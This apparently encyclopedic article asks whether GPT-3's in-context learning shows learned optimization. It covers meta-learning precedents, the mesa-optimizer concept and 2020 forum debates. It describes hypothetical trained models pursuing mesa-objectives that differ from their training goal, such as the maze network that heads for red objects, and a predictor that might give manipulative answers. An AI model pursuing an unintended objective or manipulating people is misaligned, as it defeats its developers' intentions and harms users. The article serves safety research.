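# GPT-3's In-Context Learning as Evidence of Learned Optimization

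## In-context learning and learned optimization before GPT-3

In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from examples or instructions in a language model's input, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. The term spread after the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. Some readers, many of them AI safety researchers, took GPT-3's ability as a sign that training a network to predict text had produced a second learning algorithm inside it. A year earlier, five safety researchers had coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that runs its own optimization process. Whether GPT-3 fits that description depends on several questions that are easily confused. A model might learn from its prompt, or it might only recognize a task it already knew. If it does learn, the computation may not be an optimization algorithm,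 and even an optimization algorithm need not involve search or goals.

A prompt of the kind at issue looks like this:

```
dog => chien
house => maison
cheese =>
```

The natural continuation is "fromage". This is a few-shot prompt, which gives several worked examples followed by a new case to complete. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples and found that more examples improved its answers on most tasks. Machine learning systems ordinarily improve from examples because a training procedure changes their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. GPT-3's weights did not change as it processed the examples, and the model keeps no trace of them when given a fresh prompt. The improvement has to come from the computation the network performs as it processes the prompt.

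### How a transformer predicts text

Given a stretch of text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on the earlier model GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text $x$, made up of the tokens $s_1$ to $s_n$, as a product of such predictions:

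$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

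GPT-3's 175 billion weights are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it uses those weights to compute from a particular input. Anything GPT-3 picks up from a prompt must therefore be in its activations.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3's case. One run through the stack is a forward pass. Part of each layer processes every position in the text separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at the same and earlier positions, which gives a score for how well each one matches. A function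 called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula is:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the translation prompt, the query at the last arrow might match the keys at the earlier French words, and the mixture would then carry information about the language of the answer. Because the mixing proportions depend on the text, a transformer with fixed weights can treat the word "cheese" differently after two lines of French vocabulary than after two lines of a recipe.

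A language model gets its weights from gradient descent. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ might predict $y$ as $w$ times $x$, with half the squared error as its loss. If $w$ is 1 and the only training example has $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 8. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to $w$, is $(2-6) \times 2 = -8$. One step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ moves from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Training a language model repeats this step many times on billions of weights at once. GPT-3's weights do not change while it processes a prompt, but some readers in 2020 suspected that something with a similar effect was happening in its activations.

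### Networks that learn with frozen weights

That suspicion had precedents, such as Cotter and Conwell's 1990 paper *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*. The usual way to obtain such a network is meta-learning, or training on many tasks so that the system can learn new ones quickly. An outer loop changes the weights across tasks, while an inner loop adapts the system's behavior within each task.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case that Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell built in 2001. They trained a recurrent network, which takes its input one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. At each step, the network receives a number $x$ and must output the $y$ that a hidden function assigns to it. It also receives the correct $y$ for the previous step. The hidden function changes between episodes but always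 belongs to the same family. Gradient descent tunes the weights over many episodes. Even if the experimenters then freeze the weights, the network still improves during each new episode, because the examples it has received change its internal state.

In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) tried three families of functions. The trained network needed about ten steps to learn a new function from the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR, and about 35 to learn a quadratic function of two variables, which has six coefficients to work out.

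Younger and colleagues say that extracting the rules from a recurrent network's weights is very difficult, but they did examine the memory cells. The Boolean network had given the sixteen functions a four-digit binary code, so its "learning" amounted to identifying which of those known functions it faced. Another network, whose family of functions had three continuous parameters, stored three continuous values, which looks more like fitting a curve. In the quadratic network, one signal shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number. The researchers believed this signal gave early errors more influence, much as a falling learning rate would. One could not distinguish these rather different procedures from a graph of falling error.

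In 2016 two groups applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for its actions instead of correct answers. Both used bandit problems. A bandit has several arms, each with its own unknown probability of giving a reward, and the player must divide a limited number of pulls between trying the arms and exploiting the one that seems best. Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, with the previous action and its reward as inputs. They then froze the network by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. It did better than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. Its performance fell to chance without the reward input, so the frozen network was adapting to the rewards.

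*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes its network as a fast learning algorithm produced by a slow one. The slow algorithm, or outer loop, sets the weights, and the activations hold the fast algorithm's state on the current task. Duan and colleagues kept the network's internal state across all episodes of a task, cleared it between tasks, and trained for the total reward over the whole series, which makes early exploration worthwhile. On bandit problems with ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the network had enough capacity and the weak point was the outer loop.

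RL² is a single network with no separate module for the inner loop. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as having an inner and an outer stage, though only in theory. The inner procedure can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, update rule and biases. Wang and colleagues stressed this point, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality, explicitly links it to mesa-optimization.

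Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in the same vocabulary, with training as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, although nobody had arranged a series of tasks for GPT-3. Radford and colleagues had already speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary text, because doing so helps to predict the text. In GPT-2's training data, they found passages in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. A bilingual glossary on a web page similarly resembles a few-shot prompt. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training.

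### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would follow for safety if a trained model were itself an optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for weights that give a low loss, and so does a program that compares plans before choosing one. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. They said that ordinary image classifiers, like bottle caps, aren't optimizers.

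"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that the paper gives as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and does not imply that it contains a smaller agent.

A mesa-optimizer has its own objective in addition to the one used to train it. Training uses the base objective to choose between networks, and the resulting network uses the mesa-objective to choose between outputs. Programmers specify the base objective but have no direct control over the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in a maze where every training door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned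 to reach something red would navigate skillfully to the wrong place. They also compare this, only as an evocative analogy, to evolution, which selects for reproductive success even though people with the brains it produced sometimes decide not to have children. The inner alignment problem, as they call it, is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Why would training produce such a thing? Their main argument is about diversity. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has a total budget $P$ of optimization to spend. Building a network that can itself do an amount $x$ of optimization in each situation costs $f(x)$. What remains of the budget has to cover all $N$ situations, so the total for each one is:

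$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training that maximizes this total will favor a larger $x$ as $N$ grows. If $f(x)$ were $x^2$, the best $x$ would be $N/2$, as long as the budget allowed it. Preparing a rule for every situation in advance comes to require too much of the budget, and a network that can work out what to do on the spot becomes the better option. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that situations share nothing a single rule could exploit.

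Compression also favors mesa-optimizers, since training tends to favor simple solutions and a short procedure for solving mazes takes less space than a long list of turns. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that a network that has to predict people, who often act as optimizers, might acquire machinery for optimization and reuse it. Other considerations make mesa-optimizers less likely. Developers of the time used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favors ready-made rules of thumb. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A limit on running time also discourages search.

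Hubinger and colleagues had no confirmed example of a mesa-optimizer. They wrote that the work of Wang's and Duan's groups seemed closest to producing one, but they reported that those networks ran their own learning procedures only as a claim. Learning within an episode does not show whether a network searches. The Boolean network of 2001 learned by narrowing down a list of candidates, but nobody had extracted the details needed to tell whether it scored them against an internal objective. Researchers had few tools for examining a network's internals, and Hubinger and colleagues admitted that there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer.

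Hubinger said more bluntly in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that RL² came closest to being a mesa-optimizer, but that applying the definition requires knowing whether the system is actually doing a search, and nobody could look inside and tell. He said he had no idea how often the neural networks in use were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most were not. He still preferred a definition based on internals, because a network that pursues an objective and a network full of rules of thumb can behave identically in training but differently in a new situation.

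### Text predictors as tools

Much safety research before GPT-3 assumed that advanced AI would be an agent pursuing goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticized that assumption and proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services. Language models seemed to fit this less worrying view, because a text predictor has no reward to collect in the world and its outputs change nothing during training.

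Steven Byrnes argued in a 2019 essay, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, that a system that learns only by predicting hidden parts of its data could, under certain constraints, serve as a safe and unambitious oracle. An earlier essay, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, had proposed a system that models the world without any concept of itself, but Byrnes now thought that restriction unnecessary. Byrnes answered the worry that such a system would manipulate people into producing easily predicted text by arguing that gradient descent creates no pressure to influence future data. After a bad prediction, it edits the model so that the model would have been more likely to get that item right. If a scheme for influencing future data appeared by accident, later steps would be just as likely to remove it. Byrnes later lost some confidence in this part of the argument, and described in *Self-supervised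 learning & manipulative predictions* how a predictor that interacts with people might come to give manipulative answers.

Readers of the 2019 essay raised a different objection in the comments. One feared that a "daemon", the older word for roughly what Hubinger and colleagues renamed a mesa-optimizer, would arise while training searched for models that predict well. Byrnes expected the trained model to be a passive store of concepts for other software to consult. But when another reader said that predictors lacked search, Byrnes replied that search would be an essential part of future predictors and was not dangerous in itself.

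Byrnes's argument is more vulnerable to the objection about daemons. Gradient descent looks backward, but this fact about the base optimizer doesn't establish what criterion a mesa-optimizer inside the predictor would use to choose its outputs, or whether that criterion would stay harmless outside training. The considerations that Hubinger and colleagues listed also make it plausible that training on web text could produce a mesa-optimizer, since the text is extremely varied and people wrote most of it. In 2019 this was speculation about GPT-2 and its successors. When GPT-3 later picked up tasks from its prompt, this reminded some readers of RL², although nobody had set out to train GPT-3 as a learner.

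## The GPT-3 paper and its first readers, May to July 2020

Brown and colleagues announced GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper, for which they trained eight models of nearly identical design on 300 billion tokens of text each. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and only the largest is called simply GPT-3. All eight could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, which limited how many examples fit into a prompt.

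"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested the models in three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contains an instruction in plain English but no examples. The one-shot condition adds a worked example, and the few-shot condition adds more. The established alternative was fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on thousands of labeled examples of one task.

For most tasks, the researchers drew the few-shot examples at random from the task's training set. Because more examples did not always help, they tried a few numbers of examples on the development set, if the task had one, and used the best number for the final test. The few-shot scores therefore depended on somewhat more labeled data than the prompts contained.

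### Scores by number of examples and by model size

Across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, the average zero-shot score rose steadily with model size, and the average few-shot score rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

The gains varied widely between tasks. The scores below are for the largest model. They are percentages of correct answers, except for the translation scores, which use BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

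| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot | Examples in few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 64 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 64 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 64 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 50 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 50 |
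| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 100 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 |

On TriviaQA, few-shot GPT-3 outscored fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On Winograd, examples in the prompt made no clear difference. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was still at chance with 32 examples.

The researchers designed the symbol task to be unlikely to appear in the training text. A random punctuation mark or space separates the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model has to produce "succession". They plotted accuracy against the number of examples and called the result an in-context learning curve. Larger models had steeper curves, and describing the task in words also improved accuracy. With 100 examples, the model with 13 billion weights restored 27.3% of the words, and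 GPT-3 restored 67.2%.

For arithmetic they used 2,000 random problems of each type, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The results for two-digit addition depended heavily on size:

| Weights | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 0.7% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
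| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noted that GPT-3's wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. Some early readers objected that a model could make the same mistake by applying memorized single-digit sums column by column. A search for equations would also miss sums that appear in ordinary prose, such as a list of the calories in a breakfast. But column-by-column recall can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of random two-digit additions require a carry from the units column, and GPT-3 got all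 of them right.

A less formal test used invented words. The prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gave a sentence containing the word. GPT-3 then had to use other made-up words in sentences, given only their definitions. The researchers defined a "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote about one that an uncle had given as a gift. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but has a plausible past tense. The test produced only five sentences, though the researchers did not pick them from a larger set.

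### What the paper meant by "meta-learning"

Other writers had called this way of using a language model "zero-shot transfer". Brown and colleagues found that name confusing, since the prompt often includes examples, and chose "meta-learning" instead. They explained the choice in the footnote where they leave open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks or recognizes old ones.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is also cautious in its related-work section. It calls its method structurally closest to RL², the bandit-playing network of 2016, but says only that language-model training produces an ability to adapt to tasks "or at least recognize" them. The comparison is about where the adaptation takes place and doesn't establish that GPT-3 had acquired a procedure like the one in RL².

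The limitations section returns to the question and describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3's place on this range might vary by task. Unscrambling words and using nonsense words seemed especially likely to be learned from the prompt, whereas the ability to translate must have come from training. They added that it isn't clear even for people what is learned from scratch and what comes from earlier examples.

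"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argued that GPT-3 learned the word puzzles from the examples in its prompt, because it could rarely solve them without examples and such artificial tasks were unlikely to occur in the training text, although the paper could not confirm this. This evidence is suggestive, but GPT-3 could have failed without examples for other reasons. On the symbol task, a single example raised accuracy from 8.3% to 45.4%, and one example is very little to learn a procedure from. Web text contains many misspelled and strangely punctuated words, so GPT-3 may already have been able to recover a word from a damaged version and needed the example only to identify the task.

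### Branwen: varied data forces a network to learn to learn

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen featured GPT-3 in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). Branwen's commentary on the paper became the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which has grown since. Branwen thought researchers had shown surprisingly little interest in a remarkable result. GPT-3 seemed to learn new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had designed it for meta-learning. Branwen took this to imply that its attention mechanisms worked as "fast weights" that had "learned to learn" because the training data was varied enough to force them to.

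Fast weights are temporary connection strengths that a network computes from its current input, as opposed to the slow weights that training sets. A small rearrangement shows why attention might count as an example. Leaving out the softmax and the scaling, an attention layer responds to a query $q$ by adding up the values $v_i$ at the available positions, each multiplied by the match between its key $k_i$ and the query:

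$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{T} q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\, q$$

The expression in large brackets is a matrix that multiplies the query, as an ordinary weight matrix would. Each additional token in the prompt adds a term to it. In this sense, a prompt changes something that works like weights, even though the trained weights stay the same. Such a matrix can store associations, for example between English words and their French translations, for later lookup. But the network has learned to learn only if training also found keys and values that use this store well on unfamiliar tasks. Branwen inferred this from GPT-3's performance, without measurements from inside the network.

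Branwen's explanation of why training would produce such a thing starts from the idea that neural networks are "lazy". Early in training, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to memorize examples or pick up superficial patterns. A short table of sums takes less room than a general method of addition, but internet text contains far too many sums for a table, so a network that must predict them all eventually does better with the method. Branwen applied the same reasoning to whole tasks. If the tasks in the text vary too much for the network to learn each one separately, it does better with a generic procedure for working out the task at hand. On this account, GPT-2 had apparently been too small to find such a procedure, or had not trained on enough data.

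This is close to the diversity argument of Hubinger and colleagues. Both arguments give a reason to expect some general procedure, but little reason to expect a particular kind. Branwen also describes meta-learners as learning a fast form of Bayesian inference, in which a system assigns prior probabilities to the possible tasks and updates them as examples arrive. A system could do that by choosing among tasks it already knows, and varied training data would then have produced a very good task recognizer. The Boolean network of 2001 was a small example of this.

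Branwen also believed that the published tests understated GPT-3's abilities. GPT-3's tokens divide numbers and words into irregular chunks, which makes tasks with individual digits and letters harder. By Branwen's account, adding commas to the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition. Tokenization would also explain much of the poor performance on anagrams, which makes the low scores weaker evidence that GPT-3 could not learn. A later appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that models trained on human writing become agents when suitably prompted, because they imitate agents. Because that argument depends on imitation, it would apply even if GPT-3 only recognized tasks it had learned in training.

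### Shah: general reasoning without evidence of search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote summaries for the Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft assessment soon after the paper appeared. Shah took the paper's central hypothesis to be that language is so diverse that predicting it well requires adapting to the input, so a good language model will be a meta-learner even if no one designs it to be one. Shah called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of an idea people had quietly suggested for a long time, that ordinary gradient descent on enough different tasks could produce general reasoning and quick adaptation.

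Shah also thought that GPT-3 gave some empirical support to the concern behind *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but only to the claim that networks learn to reason generally, not to the claim that they learn to search for ways to achieve a mesa-objective. Someone could therefore accept Shah's reading and still deny that GPT-3 was a mesa-optimizer as the 2019 paper defined the term. Shah referred readers to an existing discussion of whether that term was too narrow.

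Shah was puzzled that GPT-3 needed 50 examples to work out that it was supposed to add. One example ought to be enough, because there are hardly any rival ideas of addition to rule out. Since larger models reached a given score with fewer examples, Shah supposed that some kind of general reasoning ability was increasing with size, and wanted to know how it worked inside the network.

The paper's full results for two-digit addition answer part of the question. The researchers supplied 50 examples in the few-shot condition, but GPT-3 needed only one to reach 99.6%. The model with 13 billion weights did worse with 50 examples (55.5%) than with one (73.0%). The questions also contained the word "plus", so a model that understood English did not need to infer the operation from the examples. In the 2001 experiments, by contrast, the examples were the only clue to the hidden function.

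The gains on larger numbers are harder to explain, though. Going from one example to 50 raised GPT-3's accuracy from 65.5% to 80.2% on three-digit addition, and from 14.0% to 25.5% on four-digit addition. GPT-3 could hardly have needed the 49 extra examples to identify the operation, so perhaps it was improving its method of adding as it went along. Another possibility is that the examples only made correct answers a more likely continuation of the text. In *Alignment Newsletter #152*, a later issue, Shah described prompting GPT-3 as designing an input whose most likely continuation would have it perform the desired task. On the web, a question about addition might be followed by a joke, a wrong answer or another question. After 50 correct sums, another correct sum is the likely continuation, and a model that already knew how to add would become more accurate simply by predicting one.

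### What rising few-shot curves can show

A rising curve shows that GPT-3 was using information from the examples, since nothing else had changed, but not that the examples had taught it the task. A single example improved French-to-English translation from 21.2 to 33.7 BLEU, a larger gain than the next 63 examples produced. One example is too little to teach French, and Brown and colleagues attributed the ability to translate to training. Similarly, the sample questions in a TriviaQA prompt raised the score by seven points, though they did not supply the facts needed for the next question.

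Examples in the prompt can show the model what form the answer should take. In the LAMBADA benchmark, a model must predict the last word of a passage. An ordinary language model cannot tell that the next word must end the passage, so it may predict a word that would continue the sentence. The researchers rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank at the end, followed by an arrow and the missing word. In this format GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several examples but only 72.5% with one, which was below its 76.2% in the ordinary zero-shot test. They suggested that one example was too few for the model to recognize the pattern. With several examples, the model does learn, in a sense, that the answer should be one word long.

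The growing gap between large and small models also has more than one possible explanation. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models were more proficient meta-learners. But larger models can also do more tasks, and a prompt can bring out only the skills that a model has, so examples would help larger models more even if they were no better at learning from examples. The smallest model got 2% of two-digit additions right with 50 examples. If it could not add, making the task clearer would not have helped.

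The invented words are better evidence that GPT-3 could learn something new from a prompt, because it could not have learned what a Gigamuru was in training. Still, GPT-3 presumably already knew how to write a sentence about a musical instrument and had to attach a new name to that knowledge, which is different from learning a new rule for turning inputs into outputs. The symbol task comes closer to requiring a new rule, and accuracy kept rising well after the first example. But the researchers did not vary the examples in ways that would show whether GPT-3 was learning the rule better or becoming more certain about which familiar skill to use. Experiments from 2021 onwards investigated this question.

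Even if GPT-3 did learn some of these tasks from its prompt, its scores would not show how. It might have narrowed down a list of candidate rules, looked up similar cases in something like Branwen's fast weights, or adjusted an internal model step by step to fit the examples. Only the third method is clearly an optimization algorithm, but all three could produce scores that rise with the number of examples, and rise faster in a larger network.

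Brown and colleagues used the word "search" once, when describing GPT-3's anagram tasks. In these tasks, the model receives a word with some of its letters shuffled, such as "criroptuon" for "corruption". Because the scrambled letters do not always determine a single word, they wrote that the model has to perform some search to find the right one. With 100 examples, GPT-3 solved 39.7% of the anagrams in which the first two and last two letters stayed in place, and 15.1% when only the first and last did. A person would probably try different arrangements and reject those that aren't words, which resembles the search in the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. A network might instead retrieve a word with matching letters without generating and comparing candidates. The remark about search describes what the puzzle requires, and nobody had yet examined how GPT-3 solved it.

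## The argument over whether GPT-3 contained an optimizer, August and September 2020

In August 2020, a more detailed argument about optimizers inside trained networks began on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers post. The argument was first about a network that played bandit games, and readers soon extended it to GPT-3.

### What a bandit-playing network could show

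Adam Scholl, who did not work in machine learning or safety research, posted notes on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, head of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind. Botvinick had described one learning algorithm giving rise to another inside a network, which apparently surprised the team that trained it. The results came from *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a 2018 paper by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues that built on their 2016 bandit experiments.

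As before, the recurrent network kept adapting to new tasks after the researchers froze its weights. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain works in a similar way, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly by itself. They expected an inner learning algorithm to emerge whenever reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on a set of similar tasks.

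One experiment used a two-stage game. The player's first choice usually leads to one of two places but occasionally leads to the other, and at any given time one place gives better rewards. Suppose a choice leads to the less likely place and the player is rewarded there. A simple learner repeats that choice, while a learner with a model of the game switches, because the other choice leads to that place more reliably. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it was a simple, "model-free" one.

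Scholl presented the study as an example of mesa-optimization, and many readers agreed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it crazy that learning continued after the weights were frozen, and took this as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. Branwen replied that the same thing happened in Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, and of course in GPT-3.

Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory. A bandit player cannot see how often each arm pays, so any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. If every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then an arm that has paid $s$ times in $n$ pulls has an expected payout rate of:

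$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

An arm that has paid three times out of four gets an estimate of about 0.67, while an untried arm gets 0.5. A player that ignored $s$ and $n$ would do badly, so successful training will produce a network that keeps track of something like them. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and moves the paddle according to the ball's position. Shah thought the bandit network could reasonably be described either as responding to its observations or as running a separate learning algorithm, but found the result unsurprising either way. Shah was bothered that the post had become the Alignment Forum's most upvoted, even though readers could have predicted its result in advance.

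Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, had already pointed out that a crude rule might be enough. The network could choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise choose whichever option had done best over the last ten steps. This rule would keep adapting after the weights were frozen, but it would not consider possible actions and score them against an objective. Hubinger agreed that the study was not new and that it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization, because it revealed nothing about the network's internal structure.

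Scholl found this hard to reconcile with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger had co-written, because it named these experiments as the closest thing to mesa-optimizers in existing research. The two positions are compatible, since a network can be the best available candidate even if nobody has confirmed what it does internally. Scholl also argued that the two-stage game gave evidence about the network's internals. Wang and colleagues had designed the game to detect a learner that plans ahead with a model, and to Scholl such planning sounded like search. Scholl also found it hard to imagine how the maze-solving network in Duan and colleagues' RL² paper could reliably find exits without searching for them.

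These are better arguments than the continued improvement on bandits, but they still rely on inferring an algorithm from behavior. In the two-stage game, a network could learn a fixed rule to repeat its choice when a reward follows a usual move and switch when a reward follows an unusual one. This would produce the same pattern without planning during play. Scholl's remaining argument was that if the prefrontal cortex acquires its abilities this way, and people can search, the method can produce search in a large enough system. That argument depends on the neuroscience being right, and it concerns future systems more than the small network in the study.

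### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, responded with a post that distinguished mesa-optimizers that search from those that don't. The post drew on Demski's earlier essay *Selection vs Control*, which argued that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things. Selection means looking through many possibilities and picking one, as gradient descent does with weights or a chess program does with moves. Control means steering towards a goal as events unfold, as a thermostat does, or an organism, or a guided missile, which cannot try several flights and keep the best one. Demski had no formal definition, and complained that the work on mesa-optimizers covered selection and explicitly left out control.

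In the new post, a mesa-searcher is a trained network that performs selection internally, and a mesa-controller is one that only steers. Wichers's rule for bandits would at most make the network a mesa-controller, and the 2019 definition covers only mesa-searchers. Demski saw some merit in this restriction, because a network that searches explicitly could model the world, including its own training process, and make sophisticated plans. Search might also be easier to rule out in theory, because training that strongly rewarded speed could favor a stored table of answers over the search that had found them. But such a table can be far larger than a program that computes the answers, and Hubinger pointed to his own counterexample, in which favoring the smallest possible circuit does not eliminate a searching mesa-optimizer.

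But Demski worried that the restriction would exclude something dangerous. A thermostat poses little threat, but a network with its own reinforcement learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in novel, clever ways. The two-stage game also suggested that the inner algorithm might use a model of the world even when the outer one did not. Demski called such networks mesa-learners.

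Demski and Branwen offered different explanations for why training, itself a learning algorithm, would produce a second one. Demski suggested that if rewards are rare, an inner algorithm might supply its own more frequent reward signal. That would be close to the account of mesa-objectives in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with reinforcement learning in place of search. Demski thought it more likely that the outer algorithm learns too slowly and the inner one adjusts faster. Branwen considered the matter less mysterious. A narrow algorithm can be much more efficient than a general one, so it is useful for a slow, general training algorithm to produce a fast, specialized one. On this account, the inner learner can be real but quite limited. In Dactyl, for example, training produced a network that could adjust to many variations of a robot hand within a few moments but would be useless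 at the strategy game Dota 2.

Demski then asked why people readily discussed mesa-optimization in the bandit network but only speculatively in GPT-3, when both kept improving with fixed weights. Demski saw no grounds for expecting the inner learner to be more agent-like in one case than in the other, and thought people were treating them differently for a spurious reason, which was that text prediction sounds harmless while a reinforcement learner sounds like something that pursues goals.

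A more serious reason is that apparent learning may only be good prediction. Demski's example was a world where the weather is usually sunny, but one rainy day makes another more likely. A fixed predictor that models this pattern will assign rain a higher probability after a rainy day, which resembles learning from one example. If longer rainy spells are more likely to continue, its forecasts during a spell improve with each additional day. The patterns could also change from month to month, so that rainy days sometimes alternate with sunny ones and sometimes come in pairs. A predictor that handles all this starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, but it may still contain only a very good model of the weather and no second learner.

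The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, a critic of the GPT-3 paper, had similarly argued that GPT-3 was more likely to be using the sums in its prompt to recognize that the text was about addition than to be learning to add from them. People called this "task location", because the model finds one of the many tasks it already knows. Demski accepted the distinction but found it blurry in practice. When GPT-3 wrote literary parodies of Harry Potter, it drew on a great deal of prior knowledge and could not have relearned the skill in an alien language, but it was still performing a novel task after a minimal demonstration.

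Demski therefore described a spectrum from locating a task to learning one on the fly. The Pong player looking at the ball is near the locating end, and a general learning algorithm that can exploit almost any regularity is at the learning end. Demski wasn't sure where GPT-3 belonged.

Where GPT-3 falls between locating tasks and learning on the fly matters for safety because it affects how far the model's behavior can stray from its training. If GPT-3 only locates tasks, its training text tightly constrains what it can do. If it learns on the fly, it can acquire abilities that nobody saw in training and has more room to pursue an unintended goal competently. Vaniver, another participant, agreed that learning on the fly would undermine any safety case that relied on a system's lack of ability. But Vaniver warned that task location might not be much safer, because people who misunderstood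 how a model groups situations could still misjudge what it would do in a new one.

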